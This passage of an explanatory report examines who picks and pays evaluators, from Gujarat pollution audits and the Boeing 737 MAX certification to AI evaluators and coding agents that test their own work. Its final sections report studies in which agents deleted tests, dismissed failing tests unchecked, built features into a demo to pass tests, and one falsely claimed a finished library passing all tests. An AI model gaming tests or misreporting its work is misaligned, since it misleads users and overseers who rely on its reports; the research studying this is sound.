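|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Assuming auditors never wrongly failed a factory, it also cut the share of passes that were false from about a third under the normal system to one in 12.

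Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not chosen them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than those in the comparison group. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

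The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most but often stayed above the limit, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for severe violations. Accurate audits therefore helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

#### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, repeat readings alone would be a weak check because auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. Higher fees without repeat readings would let auditors keep the extra money and still take bribes.

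The accuracy payments began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the normal system. This suggests that the payments made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that repeat readings helped. Audit firms that had recently been checked at a factory under the normal system reported more accurately at such factories.

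Extra income alone did not make auditors honest, since audit firms that worked under both systems still gave more lenient reports to the factories that paid them directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing the whole arrangement than for changing any one part of it. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because an engineer can return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, measure the same pollutant and compare the two readings.

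### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings, so they can also shop around. In a theoretical model, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) showed that competition between rating agencies can make the market work less well, because issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more during booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and agencies risk less damage to their reputations.

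The evidence is consistent with this concern. As Duflo and colleagues recount, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

AI companies have even more freedom than device makers, because they often don't need an outside evaluation at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes did most outside evaluations, with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff in total. Philanthropists and AI companies provided most of the funding.

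The developer usually chose which evaluator to invite, and the two sides negotiated a confidential contract covering what to test and what to publish. Few evaluators got access more than a few weeks before a model's release, and some had only days. Most could send the model questions and read its answers, but could not examine its internal workings or training data. Some also faced strict limits on the number of questions, or found that the developer had changed the model during the test.

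These conditions can affect the result without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an evaluator needs 20 days to find a dangerous ability but has access to the model for only five. It can truthfully report that it found nothing, but the developer has influenced the verdict by setting the schedule, even if it chose the best evaluator available.

Evaluators who take no money can also come under pressure, because they depend on AI companies for access to models. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. But an evaluator that can't test new models can contribute little. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead companies to deny them future access.

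Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to outside review but leaves it much discretion. When the policy requires a review of a risk report, Anthropic appoints the reviewers. They are supposed to know AI safety well and have no major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic decides who qualifies. METR's access to an unredacted risk report went well beyond what Brundage and colleagues found to be normal, but Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's evidence.

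The EU has gone a little further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary, and that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Because so few evaluators are available, the exception for companies that can't find one could matter a great deal.

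#### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Companies usually pay their own auditors, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues call "auditee pays". They warn that it can turn audits into rubber stamps, and cite the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose accounts concealed huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting. It was partly judging work it had helped to design, as a certifier would be if it sold advice on how to get its own certificate.

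They discuss several other ways to pay evaluators. Each removes some of the developer's influence but could create a new problem.

| Who would pay | Why it might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore damage beyond what the policy covers |
| A fund run by a regulator | The evaluator's income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer | The regulator may choose badly or face political pressure |
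| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They want products that work reliably | They may care little about harm to anyone else |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | Developers may jointly control whoever spends it |

A levy need not be large. A 0.1% levy on combined annual AI company revenues of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million in annual funding that Brundage and colleagues report for Britain's AI Security Institute.

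They recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence about which works best. They do recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and that people wait before moving between jobs at developers and auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or want to audit it, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. This calls for more caution about their claim that private auditors are needed than about their criticism of auditors' incentives.

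They are perhaps too generous about European product law. They say that combining self-declaration with notified bodies aligns everyone's incentives, and they don't discuss the fake hip.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who pays for AI evaluations would not be enough. If a levy funded them but each developer still chose its evaluator, lenient evaluators would continue to get more work. An AI version of the experiment would also assign evaluators, pay them enough to test properly, and have someone else repeat a random sample of the tests.

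A second team could easily rerun a hacking test with the same model and setup and compare the scores. It could also test the version customers use, which would help catch a developer that submitted one model and sold another, as PIP did with its silicone. But two teams can't settle whether a model is safe enough by comparing scores, and paying evaluators to agree on such questions could discourage useful dissent.

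Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same kind of work. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and an expert on biological weapons can't simply replace one on deceptive behaviour. For now, it might be more practical for someone other than the developer to choose the best-qualified evaluator for each risk.

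#### Can reputation keep evaluators strict?

Evaluators can reply that leniency would hurt them, because they have little to offer except their judgement. A non-profit that approved a model just before it caused a disaster could lose its donors and staff. Evaluators' skills are also scarce, so if only two organisations can test for a particular danger, a developer that dislikes one can only turn to the other. METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence that an evaluator can disagree with a company and still work with it again.

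This argument is stronger for AI evaluators than for the notified bodies of 2012. Researchers and journalists read METR's reports closely, while few patients could have named the body that certified their hip implant. Donors also have less reason than paying customers to prefer a favourable verdict.

But reputation can encourage leniency as well as strictness. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency was valuable to auditors because the factories hired them. Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect and still failed over Enron. Reputation encourages strictness only if the people who choose the evaluator want it, or need to persuade someone who does.

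Scarce skills limit a developer's choice of evaluators, but they also leave evaluators with few developers to work for. An evaluator that loses access to one of the three or four leading companies may lose a large part of its work. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about Enron and Wirecard (a German payments company that collapsed in 2020), whose auditors faced pressure to keep large clients.

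Outsiders can judge this arrangement better if they know what the developer did after an unfavourable report. A developer that invites a critical evaluator back with the same access gives other evaluators a reason to speak freely. If it quietly switches to another, the published reports may all look favourable, and the remaining evaluators will have learned that criticism can lose them work.

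## When the regulator delegates certification to the maker

American aircraft makers have less freedom than the implant makers who choose their own notified bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and publishes the rules, and no maker can take its design to a more lenient agency. But the makers' own employees do much of the judging of designs on the FAA's behalf.

### How the FAA shares its authority

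Before selling a new airliner, the maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The two sides first agree which rules apply. The maker then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test, and the FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, company engineers produce the evidence, and a company employee authorised to act for the FAA decides whether it shows compliance. The FAA can take back any delegated finding, and it issues the type certificate itself.

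These employees work in a company unit that the FAA authorises under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing's unit is the largest. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that it had 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60 people in the unit.

The FAA delegates partly because it has too few staff to do all the reviews itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The maker's engineers also know the design better than any outsider. Congress has long encouraged the practice. A 2018 law directed the FAA to make full use of it (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, 2021). Makers also have a strong reason to build safe aircraft, since a crash can cost them far more than a delay.

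The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) cites an FAA figure that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. The FAA delegated certification throughout that period, so delegation is clearly compatible with very safe flying. But pilot training, cockpit warning systems and air traffic control also improved, and the 95% figure doesn't show how much delegation helped or hurt.

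The system also changed during those years. The FAA used to deal directly with individual engineers at each company, but under ODA, which it introduced in the 2000s, it mostly oversees the company's procedures. The FAA certified two new Boeing airliners under this arrangement, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and later grounded both. Most of the good record therefore comes from the older form of delegation.

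A company employee who acts for the FAA can also have conflicting duties. A former engineer at GE Aviation told the Senate committee's staff that he had to prepare engines to pass the same conformity tests he conducted for the FAA.

### Five choices in certifying the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

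Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

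Two official reports examined how such a system won approval. Democratic staff of the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, published the other in February 2021.

#### Certifying a new version under some old rules

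Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate for the 737, a design first approved in 1967, instead of applying for a new certificate. Changed aircraft must generally meet current rules, but the FAA can make exceptions.

One exception concerned the alerts that tell pilots what has failed. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without such a system, and the House committee thought one might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

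Here the FAA made the decision itself and knew which rule it was relaxing. It had some reason to, because pilots who move between versions of an aircraft benefit from similar cockpits, and the older 737s had a long service record. But that record could not show how pilots would cope with a fault in software the older aircraft didn't have. DOT OIG found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models.

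#### Rating the danger of MCAS

The FAA's rules for large aircraft allow a failure to be more frequent if its effects are less severe. Under its guidance, a "major" failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. Someone has to judge how severe a failure would be to decide which of these fixed limits applies.

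Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The rating allowed Boeing to avoid more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) account of an earlier inspector general report.

Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 200,000 flight hours. A system that relies on it alone comfortably meets the limit for a major failure but exceeds the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 5,000. In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, it would fail about six times a year. A system that failed only when two independent sensors gave wrong readings in the same hour would fail about once in 40 billion hours. The rating therefore helped determine whether one sensor was enough.

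The FAA did not examine the rating closely because Boeing had given it little reason to think MCAS was important. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, and a warning that presenting it as new might mean a "greater certification and training impact". According to the House committee, a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency about it.

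The plan seems to have worked. The FAA did not emphasize MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The inspector general's later report, quoted by Gates, explains that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes to an older aircraft were significant. After the crashes, the acting head of the FAA acknowledged that MCAS should have counted as a safety-critical system.

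#### Assuming that pilots would react in four seconds

Boeing's rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it quickly. The assumption that they would respond within four seconds came from guidance by the regulator, the FAA, and Boeing applied it to MCAS.

Boeing also had evidence that the assumption might be wrong. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require them to, but the committee called the company's silence inexcusable and argued for a duty to disclose such results.

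One slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots under realistic conditions, even though it does not show how a typical pilot would respond. Boeing had also chosen an easier test scenario than the one the Lion Air crew would face. In a real failure, the faulty sensor would set off MCAS and several warnings at the same time. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested that combination in the simulator before certification.

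#### Making MCAS stronger without repeating the analysis

Flight tests in early 2016 showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at lower speeds. Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the requirement for high g-forces from a hard turn or climb, so MCAS could now activate in ordinary flight based on a single sensor's reading.

A larger movement is not necessarily more dangerous, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, but the House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. In June 2016, after MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight, one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensors. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing's chief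 project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its significance, according to Gates. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change, and that the agency's key certification engineers and training officials did not know about it. The FAA bears some of the blame, because its test pilots could have told their colleagues. The agency conceded that communication had been poor, both with Boeing and among its own offices, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

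#### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million on this contract alone.

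The FAA did not delegate the decision about how much training pilots need. In August 2016 it provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Boeing had allowed for up to 16 hours. Hours after its managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing had asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to remove it did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

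In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote about a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the company also talked Lion Air out of simulator training the airline had wanted for its pilots.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022. The House committee concluded that the goal of avoiding simulator training had also discouraged Boeing from adding safety features. In 2013, for example, managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator partly because it might have led to a simulator training requirement.

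### How much of this was due to delegation?

To separate delegation from the other causes, we can ask whether each choice would have been different if FAA employees had done the work.

| Choice | Who made it | Would doing the work inside the FAA have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to the alerting rule | The FAA, at Boeing's request | No, the FAA already decided this itself |
| Hazard rating for MCAS | Boeing | Possibly, if FAA engineers had questioned Boeing's assumptions |
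| Four-second reaction time | The FAA in its guidance, and Boeing in applying it to MCAS | Probably not, unless they had seen Boeing's simulator result |
| No new failure analysis after the redesign | Boeing | Probably, if FAA engineers had seen the redesign |
| No simulator training | The FAA, on Boeing's proposal | No, the FAA already decided this itself |

Undisclosed information seems to explain more than delegation does. It affected every choice except the first, including the decision on training, which the FAA kept for itself. But delegation made it harder to discover that information was missing. The FAA relied on Boeing's authorised representatives to look after the FAA's interests, and several of them knew things that would probably have changed its view.

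Pressure from managers may explain some of the representatives' silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Senior managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The inspector general also documented cases of managers pressing representatives to approve work without enough time to review it, according to Gates.

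Boeing would have faced schedule pressure even without delegation, because it was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. But if FAA employees had made the findings, Boeing's managers would not have controlled their pay and careers.

A shortage of engineers at the FAA made all this worse. The agency couldn't examine every system, and it used Boeing's descriptions to choose which ones to examine. Hiring more engineers alone might not have been enough, because managers sometimes overruled the experts the FAA already had. The inspector general found these managers "too deferential to Boeing", according to NPR's *Watchdog Faults FAA For ‘Significant Misunderstanding’ Of Flight System* (2021).

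The second crash is particularly hard to blame on delegation. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash then killed 157 people, 45% of the deaths in the two crashes.

#### Where the investigators disagreed

The House committee blamed "excessive" delegation and described the FAA as captured by the company it regulated. DOT OIG was more restrained, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also concluded that Boeing's ODA unit was not independent enough.

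The senior Republicans on the House committee emphasised in a statement published by the transport trade journal AJOT that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined.

These accounts differ in tone more than in fact. The Democratic staff accepted that Boeing had legally withheld much of the information, and they treated the crash of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was broken. But the disagreement matters for the remedy. If delegation was the main problem, the FAA should take work back, but if the assumptions were, FAA employees applying the same guidance could have made the same mistakes.

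Investigators also disagreed about the FAA's response to the Lion Air crash. The House committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. The inspector general found that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday, although the guidance was more than a decade old and left a lot to engineers' judgement.

In 2022 the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that Ethiopia's final report had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Better-prepared crews might have saved both aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely, after a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But Boeing had assumed in its safety case that ordinary crews would cope, so the crews' difficulties don't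 show that the certification was sound.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions deal directly with the failures over MCAS:

- Makers must tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a command from the pilots, including how those systems can fail.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on safety-critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.
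- The FAA approves the individual members of an ODA unit and assigns advisers who can talk to them directly.
- Interfering with a unit member's work is illegal.

The law also repealed parts of the 2018 act that had pushed the FAA to delegate more and certify faster, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The second provision is probably the most useful, because it requires the FAA to examine an assumption before company staff build an analysis on it. But the FAA needs good evidence to do that, and according to HSToday, the inspector general found that the agency still lacked numerical data on human factors such as pilots' reactions.

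Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of pilots' reaction times to correct the original mistake. A separate investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event, so the aircraft depends less on pilots reacting quickly.

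The FAA was slow to carry out some of the reforms. It missed a September 2021 deadline to review whether it had enough engineers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. By June 2026 it had still not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft.

Congress also relaxed a deadline it had set. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, so Congress exempted them but required two safety improvements across the MAX fleet. This may have been a sensible bargain, because pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different cockpits. But legislators made the decision in public and had to give the public something in return.

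Boeing's representatives continued to report problems. In 2021 the FAA found that 35% of those it surveyed, or about 11 of 32 people interviewed, raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

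### Restoring Boeing's power to certify individual aircraft

After the crashes, the FAA also took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates. A type certificate approves a design, whereas an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Every new aircraft needs one. This check can catch a missing bolt, but it would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because the aircraft that crashed had the software specified in the approved design.

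In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. Boeing's ODA unit continued to do other delegated work throughout.

The need for independent checks on production became obvious in January 2024, when a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that secured the panel. The FAA had reorganised to improve oversight, but that October DOT OIG (2024) reported that FAA managers had started a request to expand the functions of Boeing's ODA unit without knowing, as their colleagues did, that investigations into undue pressure there were still open.

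In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA unit's authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, it again allowed Boeing to issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the production line.

Alternating inspection weeks with Boeing lets the FAA compare the aircraft Boeing passes with those its own inspectors pass. If FAA inspectors find many more defects in their weeks, the agency has a reason to take back the power to certify aircraft. The comparison would be stronger if Boeing didn't know in advance who would inspect each aircraft, since Boeing could otherwise take more care in the FAA's weeks. The comparison doesn't test whether Boeing's engineers judge designs well.

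### Hidden assumptions in AI evaluations

Boeing could not change the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, but it rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which put the software under a more lenient limit. An AI developer could get around an outside standard in the same way if it chose the assumptions used to apply that standard.

Suppose a regulator requires that a malicious user have less than a 5% chance of getting an AI model to help with a cyberattack. Each attempt to get past the model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent. If the developer assumes that attackers give up after four tries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%, and the model passes. With ten tries the chance is 9.6%, and with 100 it is 63%. An auditor who repeated the developer's calculation would confirm the 3.9% without noticing that the developer had in effect chosen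 the result by choosing the number of tries.

The choice of threat scenario can have the same effect. Boeing tested an MCAS failure without the other alarms that would accompany it. A developer might similarly test a model by assuming the attacker is a lone novice, when the more likely attacker is a small group with some training and several AI tools. The result could be accurate and still be a poor measure of the danger.

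How a company classifies its product affects how much scrutiny the product receives, including whether it is tested. Boeing, for example, called MCAS an addition to speed trim, and Google treated its updated Deep Think mode as covered by tests of an older model.

AI products also change after testing, as MCAS did. A developer may test a model that can only answer questions, then let it run code, browse the web and work unattended for days. If nobody repeats the tests, the earlier pass applies to a less powerful system than the one people use.

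FAA engineers could draw on decades of accidents to judge what counts as catastrophic and how often parts fail, and they still accepted a poor assumption about pilots. AI evaluators have much less evidence about how many times an attacker will try or how much a model helps a novice. If they accept the developer's figures on such questions, the developer sets a large part of the standard, even if the law fixes the pass mark.

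## When an AI agent sets the test for its own work

At Boeing, some employees produced evidence that a design was safe, and others, acting for the FAA, decided whether the evidence was enough. An AI coding agent often does both jobs. When asked to add a search function to a program, for example, it reads the existing code, writes new code, writes tests, runs them, works out why any failed, changes the code or the tests, and reports that the job is done.

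The user supplies only the request. The agent chooses the tests and the pass mark, judges whether its work passes, and can change any of this after seeing the results. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the passing tests the user sees at the end are therefore not independent evidence.

Tests that an agent sets for its own work can mislead for two reasons. The agent may write weak tests in good faith, because it missed some cases or because it misread the request and repeated the mistake in both the code and the tests. Or it may choose tests because they pass. Sion and April cite the ImpossibleBench experiment, in which the tests contradicted the written request, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted the tests. A better test writer would solve the first problem, but solving the second requires taking control of the tests away from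 the agent.

### How much a passing self-test tells the user

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks based on the histories of real open-source programs. In each task, the agent built one feature in two to ten stages. After every stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour without telling the agent the result.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. In 52.7% of those stages the code also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed about 77% of the time when the code passed the hidden tests and about 70% of the time when it didn't, so a user learns very little from seeing them pass. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten agents, the code passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 68.1% of the time when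 they failed.

Hidden tests can be unfair if they check for things nobody asked for. To see whether this had happened, the researchers looked at 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and its work passed them but failed the hidden tests. The written instructions explicitly stated the correct behavior in 34 of these stages. It followed from the instructions in another 12 and from the existing code in the other 14.

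The agents also ended 367 stages with their own tests failing. In 321 of these, they said the failure was unrelated to their work or predated it, but they checked only 23 of these claims by running the same test on the old code. Some of the claims were probably right, since the code passed the hidden tests in 45% of stages that ended with a failing self-test. But an agent that can dismiss a failure without checking can in effect change the standard it is judged by after seeing the result.

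### Measuring tests with planted faults

Mutation testing is a way to measure how strong a set of tests is without trusting whoever wrote it. Someone plants a small fault in a working program and sees whether any test fails.

Suppose a shop charges €5 for shipping but nothing on orders of €50 or more. An agent writes one test that an €80 order ships free and another that a €20 order has a €5 shipping charge. The shop's program passes both. The table shows what happens after someone plants four faults in the program, one at a time.

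| Planted fault | The agent's two tests | With a third test, of a €50 order |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping is free only above €50 | Missed | Caught |
| Shipping is free only from €70 | Missed | Caught |
| Small orders pay €6 | Caught | Caught |
| Every order ships free | Caught | Caught |

The two tests catch half of the faults, and a third test catches the rest. But planting faults can't show whether the agent misread the requirement. If the agent mistakenly thought that shipping was free only above €50, and wrote both its program and its tests that way, the program could pass tests that catch every planted fault and still apply the wrong rule.

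*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents detailed written descriptions of 165 programs and asked them to write a full set of tests for each. The researchers had planted an average of 74 faults per program, each of which broke one requirement in the description. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and four of the six caught less than 40%.

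The agents understood the descriptions well enough. Programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote from them passed 92% of the researchers' own tests. Most of the gaps in the agents' tests were unusual cases and combinations of inputs. For example, one program has a search command that must accept several files, and a planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the fault.

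These agents had not written the programs they tested, so they had no work of their own to protect. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can write weak tests in good faith. Pooling the tests of three agents raised the share of all 12,130 faults caught only from 54%, for the best single agent, to 59%, because the agents tended to miss the same faults.

Agents can also write tests that are too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. Depending on the model, these checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. In one banking task, an agent left a harmless query out of its list of permitted actions, so its checker rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent didn't notice the omission because its own trial solution also left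 out the query, and it submitted the checker without seeing a correct solution pass.

### When nobody checks the agent's claim

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when agents keep building on unchecked work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 real projects. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent worked on whatever code the previous request had left. Agents typically declared a request done once their own tests passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the submission was right, but the agents never learned the results. Cuadron and Gupta call a wrong submission a "silent miss", and they found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a silent miss.

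On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the twenty-request chains. Chains should have a lower rate because each request is another chance to fail. At 95% per request, an agent would get through all twenty without a miss 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the agents did so 39% of the time. They completed some of the other chains by repairing mistakes before the end.

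More worryingly, when a miss left the code broken, the next request failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. Harder requests tended to come together, which explains part of the gap, but the same requests failed less often when the researchers gave the agents the original developers' code to start from.

A very crude outside check helped. When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and let them try one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked. False alarms on one in ten correct submissions reduced completion by at most two percentage points.

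Other AI models could not reliably judge whether a finished piece of code was correct. They were right 53% of the time, so a user who adds a model as a reviewer gets little new information. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

### Passing an outside test without doing the job

Giving an agent tests that someone else wrote and that it can't change may not be enough. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) tried this with two coding agents in *Building to the Test*. They asked for an on-screen data table built as a library, which is reusable code that other programs can call. A library's table appears on screen only when a program uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a small demo that the agent built. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked and see the names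 of failed tests, but not the tests' code.

| | Tests not available (6 runs) | Tests available (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in eleven runs, and 161 in one where the agent never ran them |
| Runs with parts of the library missing or unused | 0 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agents had written features such as sorting and row selection directly into the demo. One agent produced no library, but reported that it had finished the component and passed all 222 tests. To confirm that a library was unused, the researchers disabled its code for resizing columns, and the demo still passed all 29 resizing tests. In a run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

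The tests were accurate, and a proper library would have passed them all. The agents also knew that the user wanted reusable parts. In half of the 12 runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Parts of the library were missing or unused in two of those six runs and in five of the six without the warning, where the agents also had less guidance on how to work. Twelve runs of two agents on one task are enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to estimate how common it is.

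A pinned standard may therefore also need hidden parts. Ma and colleagues found the problem by checking whether the demo used the library, something the agents were not working towards. They could also have built their own demo and run the tests on that. More tests on the agent's demo, even hidden ones, would not have helped, because the demo worked.

Hiding which requirements the evaluator will check is useful even when the requirements are public. Suppose a request has 100 requirements and the agent skips 20. If the evaluator checks ten chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one the agent skipped. If the agent knows which ten, it can meet those, skip 20 of the others and pass every time. Reporting each failure on the hidden checks gradually reveals the selection, so the evaluator has to choose a new one from time to time.

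### Research agents that choose among analyses

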